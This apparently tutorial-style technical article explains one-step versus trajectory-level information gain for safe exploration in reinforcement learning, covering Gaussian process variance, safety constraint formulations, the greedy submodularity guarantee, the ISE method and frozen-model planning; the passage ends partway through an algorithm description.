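# One-step and trajectory-level information gain for safe exploration in reinforcement learning

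## Learning an environment under safety constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to behave by acting and observing what follows. Safe exploration studies agents that must learn about an unfamiliar environment without causing serious harm, such as a drone that has to find out how it handles close to a wall. The agent can take the action it expects to learn most from at the next step, or it can plan a longer course and count everything it expects to learn along it. Safety constraints complicate the choice between these two approaches because they limit where the agent may go to collect data.

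### The agent and its model

At each time step the environment is in some state, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum. The agent picks an action, such as a torque at the pivot, and the environment moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to every state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. Learning usually proceeds in episodes. In each episode, the agent runs one policy for a fixed number of steps, adds what it observed to its data, and then chooses the next policy.

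A common way to write the environment's behaviour, and the one that As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024) use in *ACTSAFE*, is

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ) + wₜ

where s is the state, a the action, f a function the agent does not know, and w random noise. A learned dynamics model is an estimate of f fitted to the data so far. With such a model the agent can simulate a trajectory before running it.

Predictions of the next state can be wrong for two reasons. The agent may have too little data to estimate f accurately, which is epistemic uncertainty, and more data would reduce it. The noise w may also disturb the system, as gusts of wind disturb a drone, and more data about f cannot remove that noise. An agent that seeks out unpredictable outcomes without distinguishing the two sources can spend its time observing noise instead of learning f.

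Many of the algorithms in this field use a Gaussian process (GP) as the model, since it keeps the two apart. A GP gives a mean prediction and a variance at every input. The input z is a state and action taken together, and the output is one coordinate of the next state, so a system with four coordinates needs four GPs. A function called the kernel, k(z, z′), sets how closely the values of f at two inputs go together. Under the usual kernels the link is strong for neighbouring inputs and fades with distance. Before any data arrive, the variance at z is k(z, z). After some observations it falls to the posterior variance, in the form that Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) give in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*:

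σ²(z) = k(z, z) − κ(z)ᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ κ(z)

Here κ(z) is the vector of kernel values between z and each observed input, K is the matrix of kernel values among the observed inputs, I is the identity matrix and σₙ² is the noise variance. The second term is the amount by which the observations reduce the prior variance.

Suppose the variance starts at 3 everywhere, the noise variance is 1, and the agent makes a single observation. At the observed input, the variance drops to 3 − 3²/(3 + 1) = 0.75. At a neighbouring input whose kernel value with the first is 1.5, it drops only to about 2.44. At a distant input, where the kernel value is almost zero, it stays at 3. As long as the kernel stays fixed, the formula uses the locations of the measurements but not the measured values.

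### What one observation is worth

Entropy is a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For a Gaussian with variance v it equals ½ ln(2πe·v), so it depends on the variance alone. The information gain from an observation y is the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty about f, and it equals the mutual information between the two:

I(y; f) = H(y) − H(y | f)

H(y) is the entropy of the observation before it arrives, and H(y | f) is the entropy it would still have if f were known. *Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) derives the difference, H(y) − H(y | f), as the expected information gain of an action before the agent sees its outcome.

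For a GP the calculation is short. Before the agent measures at z, the measurement has variance σ²(z) + σₙ², one part from ignorance of f and one from noise. If f were known, only σₙ² would remain. Subtracting the two entropies leaves

g(z) = ½ ln(1 + σ²(z)/σₙ²)

In the example above, the first observation has σ² = 3 and σₙ² = 1, so its information gain is ½ ln 4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which is about 0.69 nats, or exactly one bit. This reduces the variance to 0.75, so a second observation at the same input has a gain of ½ ln 1.75, or about 0.28 nats. With a separate GP for each state coordinate, the total gain is the sum of the gains for each coordinate.

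The gain rises with σ²(z), so if the noise is the same everywhere, the most informative single measurement is the one at the input with the largest variance, as Srinivas and colleagues note.

Some algorithms do not use g itself. An exploration score is any number that an algorithm assigns to a state and action to rate how useful visiting them is for learning. Information gain is one such score, and the size of the GP's standard deviation, which As and colleagues use, is another. Some scores behave quite differently from both.

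### The two objectives

With s₀ as the current state, the two rules for choosing what to do next are:

One-step objective: choose the action a that maximises g(s₀, a)

Trajectory objective: choose the policy π that maximises E[ g(s₀, a₀) + γ g(s₁, a₁) + γ² g(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The expectation E averages over the trajectories that the policy might produce. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, multiplies the gain once for each step into the future. At γ = 0.9, a gain ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of its undiscounted value. At γ = 0, only the gain from the first action, g(s₀, a₀), remains, so the trajectory objective reduces to the one-step objective. Much of the debate between the two objectives is about how much weight an agent should give to later gains.

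Sun and colleagues write the same sum as a recursion, in which the value of an action is its immediate gain plus γ times the expected value of the situation it leads to. They interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the agent has to leave the environment at each step. The discount also prevents infinite values in cases such as estimating the bias of a coin by tossing it forever. The agent learns less from each toss than from the one before, but its total gain still grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of tosses.

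Looking ahead matters more in a physical system than in, say, choosing which of several sensors to read. *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (Sukhija, Treven et al., 2023) points out that an agent can rarely query a system at any state it likes, and must instead run a policy and observe the trajectory. The one-step objective therefore ranks only the options available from the current state and leaves out an informative region twenty steps away.

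The gains along a trajectory depend on one another, because each observation would change the model and so lower the gain from the next one. In the running example, two visits to the same input are worth 0.69 + 0.28 = 0.97 nats. A planner that keeps its model frozen, rather than updating it with imagined observations, counts the first figure twice and gets 1.39. This error is largest for trajectories that keep returning to the same places. Sukhija and colleagues prove that the frozen sum is never smaller than the true gain, and they maximise it as a workable substitute. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (2020) takes the same shortcut and reports that it guides exploration well enough in practice.

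### Three kinds of safety constraint

Researchers usually express safety through a cost, such as 1 for every collision with an obstacle. A state is unsafe if it violates the constraint or adds cost that counts towards a violation. Constraints differ in what counts as a violation, and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) catalogues seven common formulations. Most of what follows uses two of these and a third from work on financial and other tail risks.

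The most popular safety constraint is a limit on expected cost, which requires the total cost C, averaged over episodes, not to exceed a threshold d. It fits easily into standard algorithms because expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, but it only makes the agent safe on average, so the total cost of a single episode can still exceed d.

A CVaR constraint looks at the bad outcomes instead. Conditional value at risk is the average cost in the worst fraction of outcomes, say the worst 5% of episodes, and the constraint puts a limit on that average. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, were among the first to build reinforcement learning algorithms around such a limit. The formula that Cowen-Rivers, Moens and colleagues (2020) use in *SAMBA*, an algorithm for discounted exploration with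 a limit on risk, is

CVaR(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] / (1 − α) }

with α = 0.95 for the worst 5%. Readers who compare papers should check the convention, since in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) α stands for the bad fraction itself and the same setting would be α = 0.05.

The third kind requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent stays out of unsafe states at every step of the episode. Any violation makes the whole episode a failure, however long the violation lasts.

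Two hypothetical policies show how much these can conflict. Policy A has no collisions in 99 of every 100 episodes and 50 collisions in the remaining one. Policy B has one collision in every episode.

| Constraint | Limit | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | at most 2 | 0.5 (passes) | 1 (passes) |
| CVaR, worst 5% of episodes | at most 2 | 10 (fails) | 1 (passes) |
| Safe at every step | probability at least 0.95 | 0.99 (passes) | 0 (fails) |

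Wachi and colleagues connect the first row to the last using the fact that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. Holding that expected number below δ therefore guarantees the every-step condition. The reverse does not hold, so this limit may be far stricter than necessary. For example, policy A has a 1% chance of entering an unsafe state but an expected 0.5 unsafe steps. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also stress that the two formulations are not equivalent, and they extend an existing method to handle both.

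### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

Any of these constraints can apply to the agent's final policy or to every policy it runs while learning. The second requirement is much harder to meet. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) formulate it as keeping the expected cost under the true dynamics below d in every episode, although the agent does not know those dynamics. They observe that many algorithms for constrained problems meet the limit only after learning converges and may exceed it before then.

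*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) points out that an agent with no model can learn which transitions are unsafe only by trial and error, which means violating the constraints. Methods that guarantee safety during learning therefore assume some prior knowledge. For example, As and colleagues start from a set of policies already known to be safe and enlarge it as data come in. Such a certified safe set contains only policies that satisfy the constraint under every model still consistent with the data. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues assume no safe starting policy. They aim for a safe final policy with fewer visits to unsafe states during learning, and accept that some will happen.

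The theorem in *ACTSAFE* guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the expected cost of every episode is at most d. The δ accounts for the chance that the model's confidence bounds miss the true dynamics, not the chance of a collision. Because the guarantee limits only the expected cost of an episode, its actual cost can exceed d even when the guarantee holds.

### Why caution leaves the model uncertain about danger

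An agent that avoids unsafe states collects little data in them. By the variance formula, its model stays uncertain there, much as the distant input in the example kept its full variance of 3. The one-observation formula therefore gives a higher information gain for a measurement at the distant input (0.69 nats) than for a return to the familiar one (0.28 nats). An agent that chooses measurements by information gain will go to the distant input. If it has been staying away because that input is dangerous, this rule directs it towards the danger, and the preference is stronger the more consistently the agent has stayed away.

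Cowen-Rivers and colleagues make this argument and offer some evidence for it. They trained GP models on 100 samples from a simulated pendulum and 500 from a simulated cart carrying a double pendulum, each with a region marked unsafe, and mapped an entropy-based exploration score across the state space. The highest scores were mostly in the unsafe regions. The maps are two-dimensional and cover only two simulated systems, and they treat such visual analysis as only an indication. But the mechanism also follows from the variance formula whenever the agent's data come mainly from safe places and the unsafe ones lie some distance away. Vignola and colleagues describe the same tension as a key challenge of safe exploration, since the agent has to satisfy its constraints despite uncertainty and also visit uncertain regions to gather informative data.

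Uncertainty and danger tend to go together, but there are exceptions in both directions. A low-confidence state, where the model has high epistemic uncertainty, may be safe but not yet visited. The model can also have low uncertainty about an unsafe state if the agent has already entered it several times or has often visited states close to it. GP variance alone cannot distinguish safe states from unsafe ones, because it reflects only how near the existing data are. For example, an unvisited stretch of empty floor and an unvisited stairwell have the same variance and the same information gain if they are equally far from anything the agent has tried.

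## The case for choosing one step at a time

A one-step agent takes the most informative measurement available and ignores how that choice affects later measurements. If it can measure anywhere, its measurements carry at least 63% of the information in the best possible set of the same size. This bound relies on diminishing returns. In the running example, a first visit to an input provided 0.69 nats and a second only 0.28.

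### Diminishing returns

Let F(A) be the total information gain from measuring at every input in a set A. The function F is submodular if a new input z never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it:

F(A ∪ {z}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {z}) − F(B), whenever B contains all of A

For a GP, the left-hand side is the one-observation gain g(z), with σ²(z) calculated after the measurements in A. Further measurements can only lower σ²(z), and therefore g(z). In the running example, a measurement at the neighbouring input lowers g(z) from 0.69 to 0.62 nats.

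Information gain is not always submodular. In *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, Krause and Guestrin (2012) give a counterexample equivalent to two fair coins and a lamp that lights only when the coins differ. Seeing one coin reveals nothing about the lamp, but seeing both reveals whether it is lit, so the second coin is worth more than the first. They prove that information gain is submodular if the measurements are independent given what the agent wants to learn. GP measurements with independent noise meet this condition, because for a given f only the noise varies.

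### The 63% guarantee

There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 inputs out of 100. The greedy rule, which picks the input with the largest gain, updates the variances and picks again, needs only 490 evaluations. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher showed in 1978 how much this shortcut can lose. Suppose F is submodular, never falls when the set grows, and is zero for the empty set. If Aₖ is the greedy set of k inputs and A* is the best set of k inputs, then

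F(Aₖ) ≥ (1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ) F(A*) ≥ (1 − 1/e) F(A*)

The guaranteed share is 75% for two inputs and 67% for five, and it approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as k grows.

The proof is short. Suppose the greedy rule has already picked i inputs, and imagine adding all k members of A* to them. The total is now at least F(A*), because extra measurements never reduce F. By diminishing returns, no member of A* can contribute more than it would if the agent added it immediately, and the greedy rule's next pick has a gain at least that large. The k additions together are therefore worth at most k times the next greedy gain:

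F(A*) − F(Aᵢ) ≤ k · (F(Aᵢ₊₁) − F(Aᵢ))

Each greedy pick therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k picks, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ times F(A*), and that factor is always less than 1/e, or about 37%.

A small example shows where the loss comes from. Three inputs lie in a row, with variance 3 at the two ends and 3.1 in the middle. The kernel value between the middle and each end is 1.5, the ends are uncorrelated, and the noise variance is 1. The greedy rule starts in the middle, the best single choice because its variance is largest, and then takes one end, for a total of 1.32 nats. The optimum is to take the two ends, which gives 1.39 nats. The greedy rule gets 96% of this and loses the rest because the middle input overlaps with both ends.

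Krause, Singh and Guestrin (2008), in *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes*, adapted the theorem to placing sensors in a building. They noticed that always choosing the most uncertain location pushes sensors to the edges of a room, where part of the area each one covers lies outside the room. They instead maximise the information that the chosen locations give about all the others. This quantity is submodular, but it does not always increase as sensors are added, because it is zero once every location has a sensor and there are no others to learn about. They prove that when the grid of possible locations is fine and the sensors are few, it is close enough to increasing that the greedy rule achieves at least (1 − 1/e)(OPT − kε), where OPT is the best achievable value for k sensors and ε is a small error that a finer grid reduces.

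In practice the greedy rule usually does much better than the bound. Krause and colleagues chose one to five sensor locations out of 16 using temperature data from a laboratory in Berkeley, a problem small enough to solve exactly, and the greedy choice was always within 5% of the optimum. The inequality in the proof also gives a limit for each particular case, since the value of the best set can exceed that of the greedy set by at most the sum of the k largest gains still available (plus kε in the sensor version). For large placements this limit is often much tighter than the 63% guarantee.

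Krause and Guestrin prove that, for the discrete-variable problems they study, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction of the optimum greater than 1 − 1/e unless P = NP.

### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem's most important assumption is that the agent can measure at any candidate input at any time, so no choice puts another input out of reach. The order of measurement does not matter because F depends only on which inputs are in the set.

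The 1 − 1/e guarantee also assumes that every measurement has the same cost. Krause and Guestrin allow costs to differ between inputs, as long as each input's cost is fixed. Their method tries every starting set of three inputs, completes each set by repeatedly adding the input with the most gain per unit of cost, and keeps the same guarantee. Travel costs don't meet this condition because they depend on where the agent already is.

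The kernel must also be correct, because the theorem compares sets using the variances that the kernel implies. The 63% refers to information, which does not mean that predictions will be 63% as accurate as they could be.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the list of candidates is fixed in advance. In safe exploration, the agent is confined to a certified safe set, and what it measures determines whether it gains new candidates. A measurement that provides little information itself may add a large region to the safe set, and the theorem does not account for that benefit.

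### Why results do not change the plan, and when they do

Krause and colleagues conclude that, when the kernel is known, a design that adapts to its readings has no advantage over one fixed in advance. The readings do not enter the variance formula, so each later measurement has the same information gain whatever the earlier results were. A planner therefore gains nothing by preparing one sequence of measurements for a high first reading and another for a low one. The greedy list is still guaranteed at least 63% of the information gain of any strategy, including one that plans for every possible result.

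Hoang, Low and colleagues (2014), in *Nonmyopic ε-Bayes-Optimal Active Learning of Gaussian Processes*, object that the kernel is usually unknown. Most kernels have hyperparameters such as the length-scale, which sets how far apart two inputs can be before their values stop resembling each other. If the agent is unsure of the length-scale, the readings do matter. Two nearby measurements with very different values suggest a short length-scale, which raises the variance everywhere between the existing measurements. The variance formula assigns almost no value to a second measurement close to an old one, but that measurement may help the agent learn the length-scale and so decide how far apart to space the others.

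They tested this on 100 locations along a line. The true length-scale was 1, and the agent began by assigning equal probability to seven candidates: 1, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21. Their planner looked two or three measurements ahead and accounted for how each reading would change these probabilities. After five measurements, it assigned the true length-scale a probability of 88.10%. A greedy method that updated the probabilities but did not plan for the updates assigned it about 18.65% on average, barely more than the initial 14.28%. The greedy method spread its measurements out, which is sensible if the length-scale is known but a poor way to discover it. The planner also predicted the unmeasured values more accurately, most clearly when there were few measurements.

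The result supports the objection, but it does not isolate the effect of the horizon, because the two methods also used different scores. The greedy method scored each location by its average uncertainty under the candidate length-scales. The planner scored it by the entropy of the combined prediction, which equals that average plus the information the reading would give about the length-scale. The comparison did not include a one-step agent with the planner's score. Such an agent would also have had some reason to measure close to an old location.

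Krause and Guestrin keep most of the greedy approach in *Nonmyopic Active Learning of Gaussian Processes* (2007). They first use measurements to learn the kernel, then choose locations near-optimally once they know it approximately. They prove that the number of measurements needed to learn the kernel grows only logarithmically. In the tests by Hoang and colleagues, a version of this method that found the length-scale by binary search used so many of its 15 measurements on the search that it covered the line poorly. The planner's advantage shrank as the budget grew. The objection is therefore strongest when data are scarce and the kernel is very uncertain, as is often the case at the start of safe exploration.

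### One step at a time inside a safe set

The best-developed one-step method with a safety constraint is Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration (ISE), from Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*. Its inputs are parameters, for example the two gains of a controller that balances a pendulum. One evaluation means running the controller for a whole episode and recording a safety measure q(x), such as how far the pendulum's top speed stayed below a limit. Parameters are safe if q(x) ≥ 0. The agent starts with one parameter setting that it knows to be safe and models q with a GP that has mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). It may evaluate only settings in its certified safe set, where

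μ(x) − β σ(x) ≥ 0

The number β sets how cautious the agent is. Every episode starts afresh, so the agent can move from any certified setting to any other, which is close to the freedom the greedy theorem requires.

Earlier methods choose the next setting by its uncertainty. The simplest evaluates the certified setting with the largest variance. SafeOpt, introduced by Sui and colleagues in 2015, considers only settings that could enlarge the safe set and takes the most uncertain of them. Identifying these settings requires a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how quickly q can change from one setting to the next. StageOpt, a 2018 successor, first enlarges the safe set in this way, then looks for the best-performing setting inside it.

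Bottero and colleagues argue that uncertainty about q is only an indirect guide, since the agent really wants to know which other settings are safe. Let Ψ(z) be 1 if setting z is safe and 0 if it is not. ISE chooses the next evaluation by

xₙₑₓₜ = argmax over certified x of { max over all z of I(y; Ψ(z)) }

where y is the noisy measurement of q at x. The agent evaluates x, which it has certified, to learn about z, which may lie outside the certified set. The information is the entropy of Ψ(z) now minus its expected entropy after the measurement. Bottero and colleagues replace the exact entropy with a close approximation,

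H(Ψ(z)) ≈ ln 2 · exp(−(μ(z)/σ(z))² / (π ln 2))

which lets them calculate the expectation in closed form. The entropy is 0.69 nats when z is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and about 0.11 when the mean lies two standard deviations from the threshold. ISE therefore concentrates on settings whose safety is in real doubt and has little interest in those that are almost certainly unsafe.

A hypothetical case shows how this differs from choosing the setting with the highest variance. Suppose z is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the noise variance is 1. One certified setting, far from z, has variance 3 and a correlation of 0.1 with z. Another, close to z, has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The highest-variance rule selects the distant setting. By Bottero and colleagues' formula, measuring there would yield about 0.002 nats of information about whether z is safe, compared with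 about 0.11 for the nearby setting.

For the whole method, they prove that if the certified set stops growing, ISE eventually reduces the variance everywhere inside it below any chosen level. Their follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024), goes further for domains with finitely many settings. With probability at least 1 − δ, ISE eventually certifies every setting that an agent could safely reach from its starting point, given how precisely it can learn q. Both theorems concern what the agent learns eventually. Unlike the 63% guarantee, they don't compare its progress with that of the best plan of the same length.

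### How ISE performs

Bottero and colleagues first drew 100 random constraint functions of two parameters from a GP and allowed each method 100 evaluations. ISE certified at least as much of the domain as the best version of StageOpt, whose results depended heavily on the Lipschitz constant. ISE did about as well as an existing rule of thumb that uses the GP to find settings that might enlarge the safe set and then picks the most uncertain one.

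They also tried the function q(x) = e⁻ˣ + 0.05, which is safe everywhere but gets closer to the threshold as x increases. StageOpt needs a Lipschitz constant, whereas ISE does not. When the constant was too high, StageOpt identified no evaluations that could enlarge its safe set. When it was too low, StageOpt identified almost every setting as able to do so and wasted evaluations far from the boundary.

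On a simulated pendulum with two controller gains and a speed limit of 0.5 radians per second, ISE eventually certified all the safe settings. On a cart balancing a pole, with three gains, ISE and StageOpt both certified all the safe settings after a similar number of evaluations.

ISE had its clearest advantage when some measurements were noisier than others. In problems with nine and ten parameters, Bottero and colleagues set the noise variance to 0.05 in one half of the domain and 0.5 in the other. The StageOpt-type methods chose measurements only by the GP's variance, so they kept measuring in the noisy half, where each evaluation gave less information. ISE, which takes the noise into account, certified settings further from the start and found better ones among them. In the 2024 paper, ISE combined with a search for the best setting performed comparably to SafeOpt on random functions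 from a GP and better than SafeOpt when the noise was uneven.

That paper also tested a method that measured only information about the best value inside the current safe set. It did very poorly when safety and performance were separate functions, because the edge of the safe set was rarely a promising place to find the best value, so its criterion rarely favoured expanding the set. This method and ISE both maximise information one step at a time, but the information is about different things, and that difference mattered a great deal in this test.

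None of these experiments included an agent that planned several evaluations ahead, so they support ISE's exploration score more than its choice to plan one step at a time. The theory sets β high enough to cover all evaluations together, but the experiments used β = 2, which covers each evaluation only separately. On the cart and pole, an average of 5.5% of ISE's evaluations broke the safety constraint, compared with 5.0% for StageOpt. A lower violation rate would require a larger β, which would make the safe set grow more slowly.

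### Cheap decisions and short predictions

One-step choice also takes much less computation. For the sensor problem, the basic greedy rule needs on the order of k·n⁴ operations to choose k locations out of n. Because of diminishing returns, a location's gain can only fall, so its old value is an upper limit on its current one. The program can therefore skip any location whose old value is below the best current gain. Krause and colleagues report that this cut the number of gain calculations by a factor of six. When correlations reach only a short distance, a further simplification makes the computation grow roughly in proportion to k·n.

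The exact planner that Hoang and colleagues describe has to consider every location and a sample of possible readings at each step, so its computation time grows exponentially with its horizon. With 100 locations and, say, 10 sampled readings, it must consider 1,000 cases to look one step ahead and a billion to look three steps ahead. They therefore built a faster version that explores the most promising cases first. With a horizon of three, this version took about 50 seconds to reach a good answer and about 400 seconds to confirm it.

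ISE also requires extra computation, because it must search over x and z together, which doubles the number of dimensions. For problems with many parameters, Bottero and colleagues restrict each search to randomly chosen lines through the domain.

The other practical argument is that choosing one step at a time avoids compounding model errors. A planner that simulates a trajectory feeds each predicted state back into the model to get the next one, so errors can accumulate. If each step enlarged an error by 20%, it would be about 38 times its original size after 20 steps. The one-step objective uses the model only at the current state, and the agent corrects the model with a real observation before choosing again. This correction also avoids the double counting that a frozen model causes. ISE does not predict states, because its GP maps the controller's parameters directly to the safety of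 the episode.

### When actions move the agent

These arguments weaken when taking a measurement changes the agent's location. In *Efficient Informative Sensing using Multiple Robots*, Singh, Krause and colleagues (2014) study robots that must travel between measurements. They acknowledge that the greedy rule performs well when travel doesn't matter, but show that several natural ways of extending it to paths, such as choosing the location with the most gain per unit of travel, can perform arbitrarily badly.

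Suppose a robot can travel 10.5 metres and always chooses the input that offers the most information per metre. An input one metre to the west provides 0.1 nats, and a tight cluster of unrelated inputs ten metres to the east provides 0.69 nats per input. The robot goes west, because the western input offers 0.1 nats per metre and the nearest eastern one only 0.069. It then has 9.5 metres left and cannot reach the cluster, which is 11 metres away. The more inputs the cluster contains, the smaller the fraction of the available information the robot collects, so this rule cannot guarantee a fixed fraction such as 63%.

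Hoang and colleagues encountered the same problem on a road network in Singapore, using a probe that could move only to adjacent road segments. The greedy methods led the probe away from the highways and slip roads, where speeds varied most, and made worse predictions than the planner.

A defender of one-step choice can reply that the agent should treat a whole episode as a single measurement, as ISE does. This works when each episode returns one number, such as the pendulum's top speed. If the agent is instead learning the dynamics from every state it visits, the information in an episode depends on the path, so choosing the most informative episode requires planning a trajectory.

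## The case for planning information over a trajectory

When the information in an episode depends on the path, an agent needs a way to compare whole paths. The obvious way is to add up the information gained at each step. Sun and colleagues prove that this sum is correct on average, provided the agent calculates each gain with the model it will have at that step. This condition takes a lot of computation to meet, and most practical planners drop it.

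### Why expected gains add up

In this theory, the agent's experience so far is a history h, the sequence of its actions and observations. A parameter θ describes the unknown environment, and the agent's belief about it is the probability distribution p(θ|h), which it updates by Bayes' rule. When the history grows from h to h′, the information gained is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new belief has moved from the old one:

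g(h′‖h) = Σ p(θ|h′) ln [ p(θ|h′) / p(θ|h) ]

The sum runs over all values of θ. Before acting, the agent does not know which observation it will get, so it averages g over the possible observations. This average is the mutual information between the observation and θ, the same quantity as the one-observation gain for a GP.

Suppose the history grows from h to h′ and then to h″. The total change splits into two parts, because the logarithm of a product is a sum:

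ln [ p(θ|h″) / p(θ|h) ] = ln [ p(θ|h″) / p(θ|h′) ] + ln [ p(θ|h′) / p(θ|h) ]

To get the total gain, the agent averages both sides over θ using its final belief, p(θ|h″). The first term on the right becomes g(h″‖h′), the gain of the second stage. The last term is not yet the gain of the first stage, because g(h′‖h) uses the weights p(θ|h′) instead. But Bayes' rule implies that an agent's future beliefs, averaged over everything it might observe, equal its present belief. Averaging over the observations between h′ and h″ therefore turns p(θ|h″) back into p(θ|h′), which leaves

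E[ g(h″‖h) ] = g(h′‖h) + E[ g(h″‖h′) ]

Suppose a floor is equally likely to be slippery or firm, and a test gives the right answer 80% of the time. The expected information gain from one test is 0.193 nats. A second test adds 0.126 nats on average, calculated from the belief as updated by the first. Treating the two tests as one experiment gives the same total, 0.319 nats.

The rule holds only for averages. If the first result points to a slippery floor and the second to a firm one, the agent's belief that the floor is slippery goes from 50% to 80% and back to 50%. The two steps gain 0.193 and 0.223 nats, but the agent ends with its original belief, so its total gain is zero. Sun and colleagues show the same effect with 1,000 random draws from a distribution with three outcomes. The sum of the single-step gains rose steadily, while the gain relative to the original belief fluctuated, and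 the difference between the two could be large. They conclude that information gain works as an additive reward only when the agent plans ahead.

They also warn that other measures of learning may not add up in this way. A planner can still rank paths by the sum of the GP standard deviations along each one, but that sum is not an amount of information.

### The value of an action

Additivity is what justifies the recursion mentioned earlier. If o is the observation that follows action a, and hao is the history with both added, the value of a is

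q(h, a) = g(a‖h) + γ · Σₒ p(o|ha) · maxₐ′ q(hao, a′)

Here g(a‖h) is the expected gain from the action itself. The sum averages over the possible observations, and taking the maximum means assuming that the agent will choose well after each one.

With a fixed number of steps and no discount, the agent can plan by working backwards from its last action. When one action is left, nothing follows it, so the one-step objective is correct. When two are left, the agent adds the immediate gain of each possible action to the expected gain of the best action that could follow it. It repeats this for each earlier step until it reaches the present. Sun and colleagues prove that this policy maximizes expected information gain over the agent's fixed lifetime.

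### The discount as a chance of continuing

In this theory, 1 − γ is the chance, after each action, that the agent has to leave. The chance of getting t steps is then (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹, so the average number of steps is 1/(1 − γ), or ten when γ = 0.9. The discounted value is the undiscounted gain averaged over these possible trajectory lengths.

Suppose the agent has two options. Action L yields 1.0 nat of information and then nothing. Action R yields only 0.2 nats at first, but leads to a state where each of the next two steps yields 0.8 nats.

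| Steps the agent gets | Probability | Total from L | Total from R |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 − γ | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Two | γ(1 − γ) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Three or more | γ² | 1.0 | 1.8 |

R loses by 0.8 if the agent has to stop after one step, ties if it gets two, and wins by 0.8 if it gets three. R is therefore the better choice when γ² is greater than 1 − γ, or

γ + γ² > 1

which holds when γ exceeds about 0.618. At γ = 0.5, R is worth 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.8 and the agent should choose L. At γ = 0.9, R is worth about 1.57. A one-step agent chooses L whatever happens later.

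The same calculation applies to the robot in the previous section, which went one metre west for 0.1 nats and could no longer reach a cluster ten metres to the east. If each metre takes one step, a single input in the cluster is worth 0.69γ⁹ from the starting point. That exceeds 0.1 when γ is above about 0.81, so a planner with a lower γ could also go west if the cluster had only one input. An agent that knows how long its episode will last can avoid this by planning over that number of steps without discounting. Using a constant γ also treats every path as equally likely to be cut short, which is doubtful when some states can damage the agent.

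An infinite horizon needs a discount, as the earlier example of endless coin tossing shows. If the coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the first toss has an expected gain of 0.193 nats, and ten tosses together have 0.85. The total grows logarithmically with the number of tosses, so each tenfold increase eventually adds about 1.15 nats. Without a discount, tossing the coin at every step forever and tossing it at every other step both have infinite value, so the agent cannot rank the two plans. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the value cannot exceed 0.193/(1 − 0.9), or 1.93 nats.

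Even with a discount, the value can be infinite if new information becomes available too quickly. Sun and colleagues give an example with infinitely many slot machines, in which the nth machine has n possible outcomes and its first pull yields roughly log n nats of information. If the number of available machines grows fast enough, the value is infinite for every γ above 0.

### What exact planning costs

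Solving the recursion takes a lot of computation. Every possible observation leads to a different belief, so the planner has to consider every sequence of actions and observations. With nₐ actions, nₒ possible observations and τ steps, the computation grows as (nₐnₒ)^τ. With four actions and ten observations, there are 64,000 sequences over three steps and about 10¹⁶ over ten.

Sensor placement with a known kernel did not need this branching. The variances did not depend on the values of the readings, so a fixed plan did as well as an adaptive one. That argument does not apply to an agent learning its dynamics, because each reading is the agent's next state, which determines what it can measure from there.

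The same obstacle appears whenever an agent has to weigh learning against another goal. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that most planning algorithms for agents that value information for the reward it will later bring use heuristics or approximations because of the computation required. Aoki, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Residual Dynamics for Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, describe the exact approach as generally intractable for real-time vehicle control.

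### Planning with a frozen model

The usual shortcut is to keep the model fixed while planning. The planner calculates the information gain at every state and action from the current model and treats these gains as fixed rewards. After acting, the agent updates the model with the real observation and plans again.

Sun and colleagues work this out for environments with a finite number of states, S, and a finite number of actions. For each state and action, the agent's belief about the next state is a Dirichlet distribution, which is a belief about a set of probabilities that a list of counts can summarise. If the counts are n₁ to n_S and their total is n, the agent predicts next state i with probability nᵢ/n. After each real transition, it adds 1 to the matching count. The expected gain from one more try is

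g = ln n − ψ(n + 1) − Σᵢ (nᵢ/n) [ ln nᵢ − ψ(nᵢ + 1) ]

where ψ is the digamma function, a standard function close to the logarithm. The gain is always below (S − 1)/(2n). With two possible next states and counts of 1 and 1, it is the 0.193 nats of the coin's first toss. With counts of 10 and 10, it is 0.024.

Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the gain g(s, a) and the predicted transition probabilities p(s′|s, a) for every state and action.
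2. Solve q̃(s, a) = g(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) maxₐ′ q̃(s′, a′) for all states and actions together.
3. Take the action with the highest q̃ in the current state.
4. Add the observed transition to the counts.

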